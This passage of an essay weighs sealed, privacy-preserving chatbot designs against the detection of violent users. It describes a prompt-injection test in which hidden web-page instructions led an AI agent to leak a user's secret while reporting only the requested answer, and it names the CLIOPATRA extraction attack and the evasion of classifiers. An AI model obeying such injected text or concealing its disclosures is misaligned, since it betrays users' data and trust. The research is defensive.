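Two months before Meta's launch, Christakis proposed a more flexible design called Sealed Mode. A user would enter a clearly labelled part of the chatbot, such as "Health & Wellbeing". The provider would not use these chats for training or advertising, would delete them quickly, and would not let staff sample them to check quality. Encryption or isolated hardware would help enforce these promises. The user could choose to store a profile of her conditions, medicines and allergies that no other part of the service could use. Meta's mode does not retain this information after she leaves the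 chat, which protects her more but makes it less useful for a long-term illness.

The two designs also treat emergencies differently. Christakis would allow automated checks for a few dangers, such as an imminent threat of self-harm, and would let staff read a chat in exceptional cases, under written criteria and with a record for auditors. Meta's staff can read an Incognito Chat only if the user reports it. Christakis and Swire later describe the exception in Sealed Mode as requiring the user's consent. Someone who wants help might give it, but a man planning to shoot his manager would be unlikely to agree.

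One objection is that people with something to hide would use the sealed part for everything. Christakis replies that it should answer only questions about health and wellbeing. That would exclude a scammer who wants love letters but still admit the man who keeps picturing an attack, because intrusive violent thoughts are a health matter. They are also one of the best reasons for having a sealed chat.

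Christakis leaves open who should oversee such a mode, insisting only that someone independent can check it. A provider's own declaration would be quickest but hard to verify, while a regulator's certificate would be more credible but might become outdated as the product changes.

### What protection remains when nobody can read the chat

The software inside the sealed zone still reads every word. Meta's model can refuse to explain how to build a bomb, and separate classifiers in the zone can block an answer the model would have given. When someone writes about suicide, the model can suggest a crisis line. A user who keeps trying to get around the safeguards temporarily loses access. Meta's staff never see the request, the classifier's result or the refusal.

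This could prevent some violence. If ChatGPT advised the Tumbler Ridge attacker on weapon accessories, as a media investigation claims, a model that reliably refused such requests would have withheld that help whether or not anyone was monitoring the account. The model might also calm an angry user during the conversation, which a reviewer who reads it the next morning cannot do.

But the model has little information to judge from. Christakis and Swire note that it will miss ambiguous requests, real plans presented as fiction, and harmful requests built up over many messages, just as ordinary safeguards do. Incognito Chat also starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so an interest in violence that grew over eight months would look new every time. And if the model reinforced a user's delusions, nobody outside the conversation would see it.

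Even if the model in a sealed chat recognises a plan, it cannot warn anybody. If Darren Zhou had used a sealed chat, the provider would not have told the FBI about the gym car park, and the police would have had only his former girlfriend's screenshots, if she had gone to them. Christakis acknowledges that a provider that cannot see a conversation cannot step in to prevent harm.

If an incognito chat contributes to a death, there may also be no evidence afterwards, because investigators will find no record of the chat on Meta's servers. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made this point to the BBC, according to Open Magazine's *WhatsApp's Incognito AI Chat Is Here* (2026). Companies may welcome the lack of records, because the lawsuits against OpenAI depend on what the company knew. Christakis and Swire observe that a provider that cannot read chats greatly reduces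 its exposure to such claims. Plaintiffs could still argue that the provider should have known the chatbot was dangerous.

Christakis and Swire suggest that accountability would have to move to the design stage, where the company decides what the model refuses and when the classifiers intervene. Remote attestation could help by showing that every user gets the same code. An auditor could then send that code thousands of invented threats to learn how it handles real ones.

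Defenders of encryption also argue that police have plenty of other evidence. Swire and other scholars have argued that investigators now have so much location data, device data and cloud storage that they can still investigate after losing one source. This is a good reply when police already have a suspect, but it is weaker for referrals. The sheriff's office would have learned little about Zhou from location records before anyone had given it a reason to look at him.

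Sealing also protects everyone who was never dangerous. A court could not have ordered a provider to hand over 20 million conversations if the provider had never kept them. Christakis warns of "reverse-prompt" warrants for the identity of anyone who typed a particular prompt. A novelist who asked about a poison could then become a suspect after a poisoning. A provider that kept no record of who asked what would have no such data to search under a warrant or lose to hackers.

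### Checks that send out only a signal

A provider could have software read everything but show its staff very little. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews such a system, Private Safety Processing, for business customers whose prompts OpenAI has agreed not to keep. The text stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for misuse across related requests, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of what the systems find. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to show OpenAI the text. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for people to review.

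Anthropic, by contrast, keeps data for 30 days when business customers use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

OpenAI's system does not cover consumer ChatGPT, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out, and extending it would be difficult. At a business, the customer's security staff can read the alert and find out whether an employee is attacking a network or testing its defences. In a private chat, the customer is the person under suspicion. OpenAI would receive a signal such as "violence, severe" without the sentence that caused it, and the police could do little with that.

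The signal would also usually be wrong. In the invented example of a billion users, the classifier flagged about 1,100 harmless people for every dangerous one, and human reviewers then removed most of the mistakes. A reasoning model inside the sealed zone might replace those reviewers, but to match them it would have to dismiss 99.5% of the harmless conversations the classifier flagged while keeping 80% of the dangerous ones. Nobody has shown that a model can do this.

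Mistakes are harder to correct when nobody can see them. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists appeals and software updates among the challenges. A user who wants a ban lifted may have to hand over the conversation that the system kept private. Each update also changes the code's fingerprint, so auditors have to inspect the new version before anyone can rely on the proof again.

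A sealed system could release a whole conversation when its classifier detects an extreme danger. Users would need to know exactly what triggers a release. If the provider published the classifier, anyone could check the rule, but an attacker could also test different wordings until one escaped detection. Letting independent auditors examine the classifier privately would reduce that risk, though users would have to trust the auditors.

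In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) propose that users should at least be able to see which of their data is disclosed. Their system, CORDE, keeps a user's data in isolated hardware and releases it only after "declaring" the disclosure, which means recording the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read. A second isolated system keeps the log, so the user can detect if the provider deletes an entry.

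They tested CORDE with an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using outside services. A user told the agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained hidden instructions to send the secret elsewhere. The agent sent it and gave the user only the opening hours, but the log recorded what it had sent. Declaring disclosures added only about 0.4% to the time the agent took on a standard set of tasks.

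The log makes a disclosure visible but does not prevent it. A provider could also declare a coded message that the user does not understand, and Shiina and colleagues simply assume that a company would not risk leaving such evidence. The log might also undermine police referrals, because a man planning an attack could open it and learn that the police had his messages before officers arrived. A version for emergencies would have to delay showing the entry, which would bring back some of the secrecy that the log is meant to end.

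### Scanning on the user's own device

Software on the phone could check each message before it leaves and report only those that match a forbidden category. Apple announced a similar plan in 2021 for photographs uploaded to its cloud storage, but abandoned it after heavy criticism. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argued against such "client-side scanning" in general. It said that scanning can fail, that people can evade it, and that governments or others can abuse it, so it endangers everyone's security while offering the police doubtful help.

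All three objections apply to threats typed to a chatbot. The scanner would make more mistakes than software that looks for copies of known images, because no list of known threats exists. People could study the scanner on their own phones and find words that it misses. Abuse is perhaps the most serious worry, because once every phone contains a scanner, a government can order the company to make it search for a banned slogan or an opposition leader's name, and users may not notice.

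Abelson and colleagues also reject the claim that scanning on the device is a security feature. People keep notes, photographs and letters on their phones that they never meant to send to anyone, and a scanner on the phone could access those too.

It is odd to scan a chatbot message on the phone when it is about to go to the provider's server. A classifier in a sealed zone on the server can do the same work without touching anything else on the phone, and remote attestation lets outsiders see when its code changes. But a government could still demand new targets, so moving the scanner does more to protect private files than to prevent misuse of the scanner.

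### Seeing patterns without reading chats

Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn how people use Claude without having staff read millions of conversations. *Clio* (2024) compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. A later paper, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), describes the steps Clio follows.

Clio first uses a language model to describe each conversation briefly, for example by stating what the user asked for, without names or other identifying details. It then groups similar descriptions and discards any group with too few chats or users, such as fewer than 50. A model summarizes each remaining group, and another model grades each summary's privacy from 1 (contains names or places) to 5 (contains only general details).

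Anthropic tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics the company already knew, and Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. This is good evidence that Clio can identify common uses, but a tool could score 94% and still miss every rare one.

*CLIOPATRA* presents an attack that extracts private information from Clio's output. Requiring at least 50 chats in a group protects people only if the chats come from people acting independently. An attacker who guesses what a victim has written about could submit dozens of similar chats, so that the victim's chat is grouped almost entirely with the attacker's own. Also requiring a minimum number of users makes this harder, but not for someone with many accounts.

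For safety work, Clio is best at finding many people doing the same thing. If 80 accounts request nearly identical love letters, Clio groups them, and staff can investigate a possible fraud ring. It can also expose mistakes in screening. A large group of fantasy games among the flagged conversations would show that a classifier wrongly flags imaginary fights as real ones.

Clio cannot find the man who writes about his manager. If 1,000 of a billion users are planning violence, a random sample of a million users would contain about one of them, and Clio would drop him because his group was too small. Even if Clio processed every conversation and put all 1,000 in one group, staff would see only a description of the group, without names. To warn anybody, Anthropic would need a separate link from the group back to the accounts. The company allows a small number of authorised staff to make that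 link when they use Clio for safety enforcement. But Clio is then a way of choosing whose chats to examine, and the users in those groups lose the privacy that the summaries gave them.

### Telling a parent or a friend

A company that learns of a danger can also alert someone who cares about the user. Cheon and colleagues distinguish these alerts from police reports because alerts mainly lead to care, whereas a police report can turn a conversation into evidence.

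The mildest response is to show people local crisis lines and encourage them to talk to a professional or someone they love, as ChatGPT does. Software can do this without telling anyone else what the user said. OpenAI also lets parents link their accounts to a teenager's. It says that parents cannot read the conversations, but that it may notify them by email, text message or phone notification if its software and reviewers find signs of acute distress. It says it shares only what parents need to keep the teenager safe.

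OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature on 7 May that lets an adult user name another adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the exchange, and OpenAI aims to complete this review within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short notice without any of the chat.

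OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a help page updated since the launch, says the feature is available in most countries for personal accounts. It now describes the trigger as talk of suicide, while the launch announcement referred to self-harm more broadly. It also says that no reviewer will read a conversation for this purpose unless the user gets a warning. This is unusually open, because chatbot users rarely learn that a person is about to read their words.

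The alerts probably affect what people disclose, though no published study has measured it. Teenagers have the most reason to hold back, because their parents may be part of the problem and they do not choose who gets the alert. Many of the girls in the Wisconsin survey said they would avoid or delay care if a clinic had to notify their parents. An adult who chose her sister to receive alerts, and can remove her at any time, has much less to fear. She may still learn which words trigger the warning and avoid them.

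Choice protects candour but limits whom the feature can help, since someone with no close friends has nobody to name. An alert can still lead to police involvement, because OpenAI tells contacts in its notice to call the emergency services if they fear for the user's immediate safety. Cheon and colleagues cite research warning that automated detection of suicide risk on social media can lead to confrontations with police or unnecessary hospital stays.

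Such alerts could work in a sealed chat because the software could send them without showing the conversation to anyone. No reviewer would catch the software's mistakes, but explicit talk of suicide is much more common than threats of violence, so a smaller share of suicide flags should be wrong. A mistaken alert would also usually lead to an awkward phone call rather than a visit from armed officers.

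OpenAI's feature covers only danger to the user. A provider could let the man who pictures an attack name a friend to be alerted about danger to others as well. The friend could ask him what he meant, take him to a doctor or keep his guns for a while, as a classmate or a brother sometimes does now. But a friend who shared his grievance or was afraid of him would be a poor substitute for the police, and hardly anyone who had decided to kill would sign up.

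### Narrow exceptions in chats that stay readable

As long as most chatbot providers can read their users' conversations, users depend on rules about when staff may read and report them. Cheon and colleagues propose one such set of eight criteria, but some of them need to be worked out in practice.

To limit what the police receive, a provider could report only the threat, the user's identity and the messages that show the danger, and leave the police to ask a judge for the rest. In Zhou's case, the sheriff's office received two months of his messages at once. But a report that contained only the worst sentence could mislead the police, because the chapters around it might show that the user was writing a thriller. Even a minimal report should therefore include anything that suggests the user is harmless.

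Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law from an American children's advocacy group, would bar companies from giving police access to chats without a proper warrant, so a judge would look at the evidence before police could read the chats. Without exceptions, the rule would fail in an emergency, because police cannot request a warrant for a conversation they don't know about. Companies would need permission to report the danger before police have a warrant, with enough facts for a judge to act on.

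Christakis recommends that, where feasible, providers tell users when a conversation goes to human review, or give them a log of who has had access. Notice matters most to users whose chats a reviewer or an officer read and set aside, because, unlike users the police visit, they would otherwise never learn of it and could not object. The company would have to delay notice until any danger had passed, and a judge could rule on long delays to keep the company from postponing every notice indefinitely. Some users would write less after receiving a notice, but others might write more freely, because if they knew that notice always followed a review, they could take its absence as a sign that nobody had read their chats.

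Companies could also publish how many conversations reviewers open, how many they refer, and what the police find. The number of reports is not enough by itself. A study of the American system for reporting child abuse material, cited by Cheon and colleagues, found poor reports and overloaded police. Even 200 referrals would give a useful estimate of how often referrals are right. If police found independent evidence of danger in 30 of them, or 15%, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. A sealed service could publish how often its classifiers intervened, but not how often they were wrong, because nobody would have read the conversations.

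The last safeguard would apply after the police had acted. They could still use a referral to prevent harm, but prosecutors would need a judge's approval before using the chat to punish its author. The judge could ask for evidence outside the chat, such as a weapon, a journey to the target's home or threats to a real person. Zhou's harassment of his former girlfriend would easily meet that test. Based on press reports, the case against Carli Heller might not, unless the police found the gun she wrote about.

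### Would dangerous users move to sealed services?

If one company makes its chatbot confidential while others keep monitoring theirs, people planning violence could switch to the confidential one. There is little evidence on whether they would, and most of it is indirect.

Most people do not choose extra privacy when it is optional. Meta offered optional encryption for direct messages on Instagram from 2021 and withdrew it on 8 May 2026, saying that very few people had turned it on. Christakis and Swire report that some outsiders instead suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups. People surveyed by Kwesi and colleagues were also unenthusiastic about processing on their own devices. But this evidence concerns ordinary users, and someone planning a murder has more reason to make the effort.

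Some criminals do seek out secure services. In 2020, French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service with about 60,000 users, many of them involved in organised crime, and the messages led to thousands of arrests. Drug traffickers plan for years and expect the police to be watching. The people in the known chatbot cases were less careful. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second account with the company that had banned her, and Zhou wrote out his plans in an ordinary ChatGPT account. These cases cannot show how common such carelessness is, because a careful user of a sealed service would not have come to anyone's attention.

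People can already avoid every provider by running a model on their own computer, and they can download versions with the refusal training removed. No rule about sealed services would change that. Running a model locally does not guarantee secrecy. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) points out that removing the provider does not control what other software on the computer does with a prompt, and cites reports of local models that strangers could reach over the internet. Police who seized the computer might also find traces of the conversations.

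Whether a sealed option does more good than harm depends on who moves to it. Take the earlier model, in which a listener who may report averts harm in a share *r* of the cases she hears about, and one who keeps everything secret averts it in a share *b*. Let *c* be the number of dangerous people who say nothing to a monitored chatbot but would confide in a sealed one. Let *d* be the number who would have confided in the monitored chatbot but switch. Adding the sealed option prevents more harm if

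*cb* > *d*(*r* − *b*)

Suppose again that *r* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.2, and that 30 of 100 dangerous people stay silent under monitoring. Monitoring alone then stops 35 people. If those 30 confide in a sealed chatbot and nobody else switches to it, six more are stopped, for a total of 41. If 20 others also switch, the total falls back to 35, and if 40 switch, it falls to 29.

The sealed option looks worse if the chatbot does little to calm people, and it does only harm if the chatbot encourages them. It looks better if monitoring rarely leads to a useful police response, because little protection is lost when someone switches. A provider could limit *d* by leaving the sealed mode off by default, since a man who types a threat in anger at night may not stop to change a setting. But many frightened people, including some of the 30, would never find the setting and would go without the sealed mode.
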